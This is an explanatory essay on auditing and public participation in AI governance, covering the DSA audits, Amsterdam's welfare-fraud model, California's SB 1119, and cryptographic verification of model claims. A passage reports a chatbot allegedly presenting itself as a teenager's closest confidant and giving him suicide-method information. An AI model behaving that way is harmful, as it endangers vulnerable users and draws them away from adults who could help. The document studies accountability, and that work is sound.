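Article 37 of the Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to exempt themselves, because the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines are large enough to need an audit. The same services must give researchers data under Article 40. The yearly audits have been compulsory since 2024 (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025).

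| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer, in practice | The European Commission |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Whether the platform meets its duties under the Act |
| Access | Not specified | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
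| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| Duty to respond | None | Within a month, adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing |

The platform must send its audit report to the regulator and publish it, though it can remove confidential material from the public version. Readers can compare the auditor's recommendations with the platform's response, which applicants in New York can't do.

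Because platforms choose and pay their auditors, the audits carry some of the same risk of capture as the factory audits in Gujarat. The Digital Services Act reduces the risk by banning fees that depend on the result and by barring auditors from selling related services to the platform for a year before and after the audit. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews in 2023, management consulting firms were offering audits under the Act but not under the New York law. Some smaller firms preferred to help clients prepare for audits, partly because they could sell the same service to companies facing European rules.

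European auditors also have to make harder judgements, because the Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children. No formula can settle whether a video app's measures are reasonable, so two honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the same app. A count of positive verdicts is therefore a poor guide to how well platforms protect their users. New York's auditors did have an exact formula, but it covered only a small part of what can go wrong in hiring.

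The Commission doesn't have to accept an auditor's conclusions. It can open its own investigation and fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. New York's department, by contrast, had only a list of employers that had volunteered their results.

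## What do affected communities add?

New York's hiring law depended on job applicants to read the audits and complain, but it gave them no say in what the auditors measured. The 2023 claim gives affected communities a larger role. People who live with a model's effects may notice harms that no tester has looked for. They can say which harms matter most to them and pressure a company that would otherwise ignore a bad report.

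Suppose a clinic uses a model to turn conversations between doctors and patients into written notes. A tester might find that it gets 97 per cent of words right and stop there. Midwives who work with Black mothers might discover that most of the errors are in the phrases their patients use to describe pain. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) discuss such a tool in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* and suggest that Black midwives could help decide which recordings to collect and which harms to audit. Patients can also judge whether they want such a tool in the examination room at all, which no test can settle.

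### Who speaks for everyone?

The people a foundation model affects are far more scattered than the villagers in the Indonesian trial, and no obvious group can speak for all of them. Suresh and her co-authors argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much communities can directly shape such a model.

The first reason they give is that a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share decisions. Their managers answer to shareholders, the law often does not hold them liable for what customers do with a model, and a community advisory board might criticise them in public. The second reason is that developers want one model to suit every purpose, whereas people know most about their own circumstances. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether it matters more for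 a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. A government or an open-source project that built a general-purpose model would face this second problem too.

Suresh and colleagues therefore want most participation to happen closer to where people use the models. They describe three layers. The "foundation" is the general model, and the "subfloor" on top of it holds the data, rules and audits for one sector, such as health care. The "surface" is a particular use, such as one clinic's note-taking tool.

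In one health care example, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and audit it for the risks their members have identified. Each clinic's patients and staff then decide whether to use it. In another example, a journalists' union negotiates with developers over payment for training data, because a single writer has too little bargaining power. Non-profit groups, local governments or unions would run most of these sector bodies.

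The examples are hypothetical, so they can't show whether the approach works. A body that tried to represent every English speaker would face the same limits as the developer. And if a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the developer, the sector body and the company that runs the chatbot could each blame the others. Some affected groups, such as data workers and the neighbours of a data centre, don't need a new body to represent them, because they are easy to find and their complaints directly concern the developer or its suppliers.

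### From being told to obtaining redress

"Participation" can give people very different amounts of power. People are informed if they can find out what a company is doing. They are consulted if the company asks for their views but makes the decision itself. They share in a decision if the company can't carry it out unchanged without their agreement or votes. They have redress if they can complain about a harm and get an answer and a remedy.

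| Practice | What people can do | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a transparency report | Read it | The developer |
| Paying people to compare a model's answers during training | Say which answer they prefer | The developer |
| Asking the public to vote on a chatbot's rules | Propose rules and vote on them | The developer |
| Inviting outsiders to attack a model | Report weaknesses | The developer |
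| Appointing an advisory council | Give formal advice | The body it advises |
| Letting people sue over a harmful product | Demand damages or a change | A court |

People can seek redress without having been involved earlier. For example, someone who had no part in designing a product may be able to sue over it. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten developers in their Index gave users a way to seek redress.

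Suresh and colleagues use a finer scale for shared decisions, with four levels: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. They apply it separately to a project's purpose, the people who take part, the form of their involvement and the decisions at stake. A project can therefore rate well for who takes part even if those people can change little.

### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

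The best-documented attempt to give the public a say in a foundation model is a joint experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. It used constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to prefer answers that fit them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers collected a constitution from the public.

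The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never heard of generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

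Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. If 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B liked a rule, it would score 0.38 and be left out. Yet if group A made up 65 per cent of voters, about 76 per cent of all voters would have agreed with it.

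*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, since the score lets a large minority block a rule, but small minorities have no such protection. Suppose 20 blind participants, in a group of 350, vote against a rule that favours answers with charts, and everybody else votes for it. The score is 330/350 × 1, or 0.94, and the rule is adopted. The public's constitution did include a principle about being accessible and adaptable to disabled people, which Anthropic's lacked, but a small minority would depend on other voters' goodwill for such a principle.

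The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness rating, relative to an existing model | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
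| Harmlessness rating, relative to an existing model | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. On its usual scale, a gap of 22 points means people would choose the higher-rated model about 53 times in 100, so raters noticed little difference. Some answers still differed. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

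This is good evidence that a different constitution can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence for the value of participation. Huang and colleagues did not compare the public's constitution with one written by, say, a few specialists in disability and discrimination, which might have reduced bias just as much. They also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. A later paper on the method, *C3AI* (2025), noted that nobody had yet investigated how well these models follow particular principles.

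The participants were a sample of the public, not a community that a model had harmed. They had no control over whether Anthropic would release the model, what data it learned from or who could use it. On Suresh and colleagues' scale, the exercise counts as inclusion for its purpose and choice of people, but only as consultation for its form and what was at stake. Suresh and colleagues also object that the researchers kept the rules most people agreed on and dropped the contested ones, where it matters most who decides. One contested question was whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first.

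### Testing by users, organising by workers

Users can also look for faults themselves. At a public testing event, an organiser invites people to attack a model and record what goes wrong. In a user-led or community-led audit, the users or community members also choose the questions. The artist who found Midjourney's plagiarism problem in effect carried out a one-person audit, and the company's response shows why such testers need a safe harbor.

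Developers also invite selected outsiders to test their models. OpenAI announced a network of such testers in September 2023, but it recruited people for their expertise in subjects the company had chosen. Other researchers have worked with queer and disabled people to identify harms and sometimes to build tests from what they learned. These projects can widen what a test covers, but the developer still decides whether to change the model. The review by Suresh and colleagues classifies how much power participants had and does not measure whether the models improved, so there is little evidence that this work makes products safer.

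Data workers, by contrast, can withhold their labour. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online market for small tasks, many of which involve labelling data. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), Amazon designed it so that workers could not share information about the people who hired them. Two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, responded with Turkopticon, a tool that let workers warn one another about bad employers.

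Turkopticon meets the standard Murray-Rust and colleagues set for "meaningful" transparency, that information should connect with people's lives and help them act. A worker who read a bad review could turn down the job. Murray-Rust and colleagues credit the tool with helping workers act together towards better jobs, but they give no figures for pay or conditions. Workers also didn't need companies to disclose anything, since they already knew how their employers had treated them.

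### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam combined publication, outside review and an advisory council when it built Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. Smart Check was much simpler than a foundation model and had one purpose, so the affected group was easy to find. About 35,000 people in the city were on welfare at the end of 2024.

A mistaken welfare investigation can do harm. Officials may demand bank records, visit people's homes and delay payments, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam hoped that its Smart Check model would lead to fewer people being investigated and more errors being found. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare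 up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. The council, which advised the city on welfare, had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials had first presented the model to it in late 2021.

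According to an account of the project on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered some of the model's variables discriminatory, especially age. It also thought the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control, and to catch very few people. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications that later went through the pilot would have been fraudulent, and the city would have run the personal data of more than 1,500 honest applicants through the model to look for them.

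The city removed age and some other variables, and carried on. Its own tests in May 2022 then showed that the model was biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
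| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the middle row, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the bottom row, because a flag against them was more often a mistake. City officials chose to equalise the middle row so that no group would face more than its share of needless investigations. That choice is reasonable, but it depends more on values than on statistics, and people who have been investigated are well placed to help make it.

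The data scientists gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which almost closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot on real applications in mid-2023, the gap reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. The city gives a more favourable account, in which the model was apparently better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms. But the city agrees that it could not rule out discrimination.

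Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. City council members endorsed his decision the following April.

It is hard to say how much the Participation Council contributed to this outcome, because its influence can't be separated from the effect of the pilot's results. The city credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the model's development, and the council did get variables removed. But the city continued for 20 months after the council told it to stop, and officially ended the project because of bias in the pilot. In early November, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also recommended stopping. The council's opposition may have made it politically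 harder to continue.

Publication affected the decision less than it affected what outsiders later learned. The city gave journalists the model's code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data, but their investigation appeared in June 2025, long after the pilot. The public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry marks the model as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and doesn't report the pilot's results, which would mislead a resident who relied on the register.

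Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always considered the old system discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on benefits that lag behind the cost of living and on the constant demands for paperwork, problems that no bias test would have revealed. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases, and the Participation Council was discontinued in 2024.

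Dutch campaigners had more direct success with SyRI, a secret national system for detecting welfare fraud. They went to court and got it banned (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). Unlike Amsterdam's council, which could only give advice, the judges could issue an order.

### Families and California's chatbot law

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about methods he used. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It regulates companion chatbots, which users may come to treat as friends. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

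The families had evidence that outsiders could not easily collect. A researcher can test how a chatbot answers a worrying question, but can't read months of a stranger's private conversations. Adam's mother, Maria Raine, read from her son's transcripts in support of the bill, including passages where the chatbot presented itself as his closest confidant, according to Particle News' *California bill to police AI chatbots for kids clears first Senate panel*. The final law addresses this kind of conversation by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging them from sharing health and safety concerns with a suitable adult.

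The families also put pressure on politicians. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that Adam's case inspired the 2026 law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill also mentions high-profile suicides involving chatbots. But the sequence of events doesn't prove that the bill would have failed without the families. They were also not the only source of its ideas. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, a ballot proposal from January 2026, had already called for independent audits, parental notification and published safety policies.

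Advocates for children did not all agree either. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that a companion bill in the Assembly did not go far enough, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these dates:

| Duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| Operators assess and reduce risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | 1 July 2027 |
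| Operators that admit children let anyone report a safety incident to them | 1 July 2027 |
| The attorney general opens a public complaint channel | By 1 January 2028 |
| Operators test safety controls with samples of children and parents, then repeat this every two years | By 1 January 2028 |
| Operators get an independent child safety audit, then another every two years | By 1 January 2029, or before first release if later |

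An operator also needs a new audit before it releases a major change if its own assessment shows the change would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, so a small company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers may avoid an audit for years.

The auditor checks whether the operator has set up and followed policies that meet the law. Parents will see only a high-level summary on the operator's website. The attorney general receives a longer summary and can obtain the report "for cause", but the operator can redact trade secrets and the report stays confidential. The law doesn't require auditors to interview families or read their complaints.

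Lawmakers weakened some of this while revising the bill. In April the bill still required yearly audits. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, also required the attorney general to write rules for auditors and create a process for qualified researchers, but the final text includes neither requirement. A separate law, AB 1405, now covers auditors' independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that it creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029 auditors must register, and they may not review their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

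The law gives families more power after a child is harmed than over a chatbot's design. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for damages if an operator breaks the rules on crisis responses, default settings or harmful conversations and the child suffers actual harm. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which should help families who want to know what happened. But only public prosecutors can sue over a missing or careless audit, for up to $5,000 per affected child if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost the operator up to $50 million.

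The Raines' campaign is evidence that affected people can help to change the law. No one knows yet whether the legal changes will protect children, because none of the new duties in the table has taken effect. It will take several years to learn whether the chatbots change as a result.

### Unpaid work and decoration

Companies and governments can use participation to look responsible without giving anything up. Mona Sloane and her co-authors, as summarised by Suresh and colleagues, distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People whose posts end up in training data without their consent or any payment are participating only as workers. A focus group that meets once is an example of consultation. Participation as justice would need a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether to build a system at all. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba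 Birhane and colleagues similarly judge projects by questions such as whether participants gain power, get something in return and stay involved over time.

Responding to even a sincere invitation takes time and effort, and the people with the most to complain about often have the least of both to spare. Suresh and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to imagine distant possibilities can frustrate them when they have urgent problems.

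Paying participants is the simplest remedy. It would compensate a welfare recipient for reading technical documents, but it would not oblige the city to follow her advice. Like an auditor, a participant who needs the fee may also hesitate to criticise whoever pays it.

Advice from affected groups would be harder to ignore if they had a right to an answer. European platforms must adopt their auditors' recommendations or justify refusing, and a similar rule could cover these groups. Under such a rule, Amsterdam would have had to explain publicly why a fraud rate of about 3 per cent justified scoring every applicant.

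Technical support would let a community test its suspicions. The Participation Council learned about Smart Check mainly from the people who were building it. Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a comparison the city had never made. A council of welfare recipients with its own statistician might well have asked whether the model treated parents differently before the pilot began.

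A veto is the strongest protection, but it also has the largest drawbacks. It would have kept Smart Check away from real applicants. It might also have kept the city from measuring its caseworkers' biases, since that comparison came out of the work on the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have approved any version. A veto over a foundation model would be even harder to justify, because its holders would be deciding for millions of people who never chose them.

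A milder rule than a veto would let a formal objection, or a set number of complaints, trigger an independent audit. In Amsterdam, this could have forced an audit between the council's letter in March 2022 and the pilot a year later. California's complaint channels could also trigger audits, but the law sets no number of complaints at which anyone must act. An organised campaign could abuse the rule to force unnecessary audits, though these would do less damage than an unjustified veto.

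These remedies are based on what went wrong in particular cases, and there is little evidence on how well they work for AI. A city or developer could test them by giving some advisory groups a statistician and the right to trigger an audit, giving others neither, and comparing what changed.

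## How can a company be checked without publishing its secrets?

California's chatbot law lets operators remove trade secrets from their audits, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for keeping figures out of METR's November report. Companies have information they ought to protect, but outsiders often need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is.

### What a company may rightly withhold

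Developers have good reasons to withhold four kinds of information:

- **Personal data.** People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. But a researcher can't find out how often a chatbot encourages self-harm without examining real conversations.
- **Dangerous detail.** A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help a poisoner. A reader who can't see any of the prompts doesn't know how hard the testers tried.
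- **Security measures.** A description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, but an insurer needs it to estimate the risk of theft.
- **Trade secrets.** Rivals could copy a new training method, which may also be the reason a model has become harder to monitor.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that public transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in the most advanced AI. They point out that companies already share secrets under agreed terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

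A company can also use a legitimate reason for secrecy as a pretext. Hicks gives the example of Uber, which cited privacy to obstruct drivers who wanted information about the system that managed them. Privacy may be a reason not to publish records, but it is a much weaker reason to hide them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Layered disclosure

Layered disclosure means giving each audience as much detail as it can safely have. Suppose a developer says its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The auditor would see every test question and answer. The company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the auditor's full report. The public would get a summary of who ran the tests, how many questions they asked, what result would have worried them and what they couldn't check. The summary would come with a statement of what the company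 had removed, why, and whether the cuts affected the conclusion, like the one on METR and Redwood's August report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could also summarise documents that the company won't hand over. The agents that METR and Redwood used made mistakes, so an auditor would need to compare some of these summaries with the originals.

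It also matters when a company removes sensitive information. Hicks explains that an organisation can do this before the information enters a record or only when releasing a copy. If a developer removes it before it enters the record, even a trusted auditor will never know what is missing.

Under layered disclosure, the public still has to trust the auditor. Some technical methods reduce how much trust is necessary.

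### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment stops a developer from changing the evidence unnoticed. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If a developer publishes the fingerprint of its model's weights in March, an auditor who gets access in June can recalculate it and confirm that the weights are the same.

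For training data, a developer can use a Merkle tree. It hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left:

parent = h(left child | right child),

where h is the hash function and the bar means that one hash follows the other. The developer publishes only the root.

Suppose a novelist wants proof that her book is among a billion documents. The developer gives her one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so she needs about 30, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, they total less than a kilobyte. She combines them with the hash of her own book and checks that the result matches the published root. She learns nothing readable about the other documents.

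A dishonest developer might give different people different roots. Hicks describes a solution from web security called Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Outsiders can check that a log only grows and that it shows everyone the same entries.

If the developer sorts the tree by hash, it can also prove that a file is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes it would have fallen between. But this works only for exact copies. If the developer's copy of the novel is missing a single comma, its hash is different, and the developer can truthfully prove that the novelist's version isn't there. A commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained only on the committed data, because it could leave the pirated books out of the tree.

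### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Cryptographers invented the idea in the mid-1980s, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. In the original form, the checker asks a series of questions. If a cheat has a 50% chance of passing each one, the chance of passing 20 is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. A newer kind, the zkSNARK, replaces the questions and answers with a single short file.

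An audit could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights.
2. The auditor sends test questions.
3. The developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proofs and marks the answers.

ZkAudit, an early system that Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, also covered training. A developer could commit to its data and weights, prove that training on that data had produced those weights, and then prove the result of a test on either. A commitment alone doesn't prove which data the developer trained on, but a developer that had secretly used other data couldn't produce the training proof. But the researchers demonstrated the system on simple recommender systems and image classifiers, which are much smaller than foundation models.

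Researchers have since made it much cheaper to prove a large model's answers. Anthropic and outside cryptographers released an open-source prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives these figures:

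| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | About 39 minutes, enough for some 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds. For a test of 1,000 questions, each with 1,024 tokens, one H100 could make the proofs in about 2.6 hours, and the auditor could check them in under five hours.

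Proving every answer to every customer would cost far more. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much processor time as ordinary software takes to read the same text. An auditor could demand proofs for a random sample instead. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its replies, the chance that a sample of 300 would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

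The company would have to commit to its replies before it learned which ones the auditor had chosen. It would also have to serve customers the provable version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its words by a fixed rule. Commercial models normally use decimals and some randomness, so an honest company running one could fail the check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when the researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the provable model's preferred words, none matched at every position.

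FlashProve has other limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation contains, and works only on models that use just part of their network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its design, and the time it takes to make a proof might reveal information about the weights. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and hasn't announced any plans to use it in its commercial services.

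Even a perfect proof of a test's result is useful only if the test is good. If the auditor asks only easy questions about biology, the developer can prove beyond doubt that its model gave harmless answers, but that doesn't show how the model would answer harder questions.

The software that checks the proofs can also be wrong. In March 2026 Google announced a quantum algorithm that could break a common kind of encryption with 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Experts had expected an attack to need at least 20 times as many. Google kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it existed. Bischoff reports that a team led by Keegan Ryan then used the same proof system to "prove" the impossible claim that the attack would work without any of the logical operations it depended on. Google's researchers and their colleagues corrected the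 flaw in April. The algorithm itself stayed secret for only a few days.

### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A developer can load an encrypted model into it, and an auditor can load an encrypted test. The chip runs the test, releases only the result and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer can't train its next model on the test questions because they stay hidden too.

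Having a secure chip run the model and sign the result is much faster than making zero-knowledge proofs, because the chip does little more than run the model. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer may keep the machine in its own building, where staff could tamper with it. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the signing keys from Intel's version, SGX, and anyone with such a key could sign a false result.

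| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the model or data since a certain date | Whether the data is complete, or the model is the one customers use |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The committed model gave this answer | Whether the question was worth asking |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data produced the committed model | Whether the developer obtained the data lawfully |
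| Secure hardware | A particular test gave this result on a hidden model | Whether someone has broken into the chip |

### Which claims about training data can anyone verify?

These methods work best for claims about files and calculations, but many claims about training data concern people and contracts. For each common aim of data transparency, Shen and colleagues identified the least disclosure that would serve it and asked who could verify that disclosure. They distinguish a written description of the data, membership access (asking whether a particular document is in the data), access to a sample, and access to all of the data.

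| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure needed | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data include personal information? | Description | A regulator may need the data, or must rely on complaints |
| Does it include my name or my book? | Membership access | Only someone with the real data can confirm the answers |
| Does it represent the population? | A large random sample, or all of it | Examine the data |
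| Did the developer license everything? | Description of licences | Difficult; regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
| Does it include the exam questions? | Membership access | The model's behaviour gives clues; certainty requires the data |
| Did data workers receive fair pay? | Description of their work and pay | Customers can't check |

An auditor who has some of the training data needs to check whether the developer really used it and whether the developer used anything else. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar text it has never seen, so the auditor can check the first by comparing the model's predictions on both kinds of text. Omissions are much harder to discover, because the auditor has to guess what is missing and test for it.

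Even full access to a developer's training data may not settle an author's complaint. Shen and colleagues mention a US court that let data owners inspect such data. An inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations. A developer could exploit this by altering texts slightly before training.

No calculation can establish whether a data worker in Kenya received her wages. A developer can cryptographically commit to a payroll file and prove that the average wage in it is $9 an hour, but the file may be false. A confidential interview with the worker is better evidence of whether she was paid.

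### The lattice papers

In late 2026, two sets of discoveries about cryptography tested how well outsiders could check an AI company's findings. Anthropic published one set in full, but Anthropic and OpenAI withheld almost everything about the other.

The published results came from an unreleased Claude model and concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that should be too hard even for a quantum computer to solve. One of the four papers describes a quantum attack that would be faster than earlier methods on very large versions of these problems.

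Anthropic sent the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, together with an assessment by a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The panel found that the attack is far slower than existing ones at the sizes people use. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards.

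The panel had 21 independent members, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that one of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards. He knows the subject unusually well, but his employer has an interest in the standards surviving. Readers didn't have to rely on him, because anyone with enough expertise could check the papers. Researchers at the internet company Cloudflare published their own analysis a day later and also found that the attack needs hardware far beyond today's.

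Some findings are easier for outsiders to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed earlier results from Anthropic in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). If an attack runs in a few hours, the company can release the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers secret keys. But nobody can run an attack that needs less computation than earlier ones but still too much to carry out. A computer can check a proof that such an attack would work, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the company's claim.

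Anthropic said it had found no better way for ordinary computers to break the main lattice systems, but nobody could check how hard it had looked for other attacks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a weakness exists. If a search that would find it 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. The panel therefore asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each.

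The two weeks of confidential review also had a drawback. Rumours spread before the release, and Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance copy, tried to calm people by posting that he didn't think the result affected Bitcoin. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". A short statement from the company about which systems were safe could have prevented some of the alarm without revealing the attack.

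### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed, in consultation with the companies, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to the statement on the NSA website.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

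Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. They had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies published | Four papers | The existence of the weaknesses and some general assurances |
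| Who assessed them | The panel, IBM, Cloudflare and the NCSC | US agencies and the NCSC |
| What other experts could check | The mathematics and the estimated cost of an attack | Almost nothing |
| What the public had to take on trust | How hard Anthropic had searched for other attacks | Which algorithms are weak, how practical an attack is, and whether the two companies really worked separately |

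The British confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly exaggerated the discovery. But it is weaker evidence than a second independent audit would be, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and readers can't tell whether British experts tested it themselves. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it protects American codes but also breaks foreign ones, and a secret weakness can help it break them.

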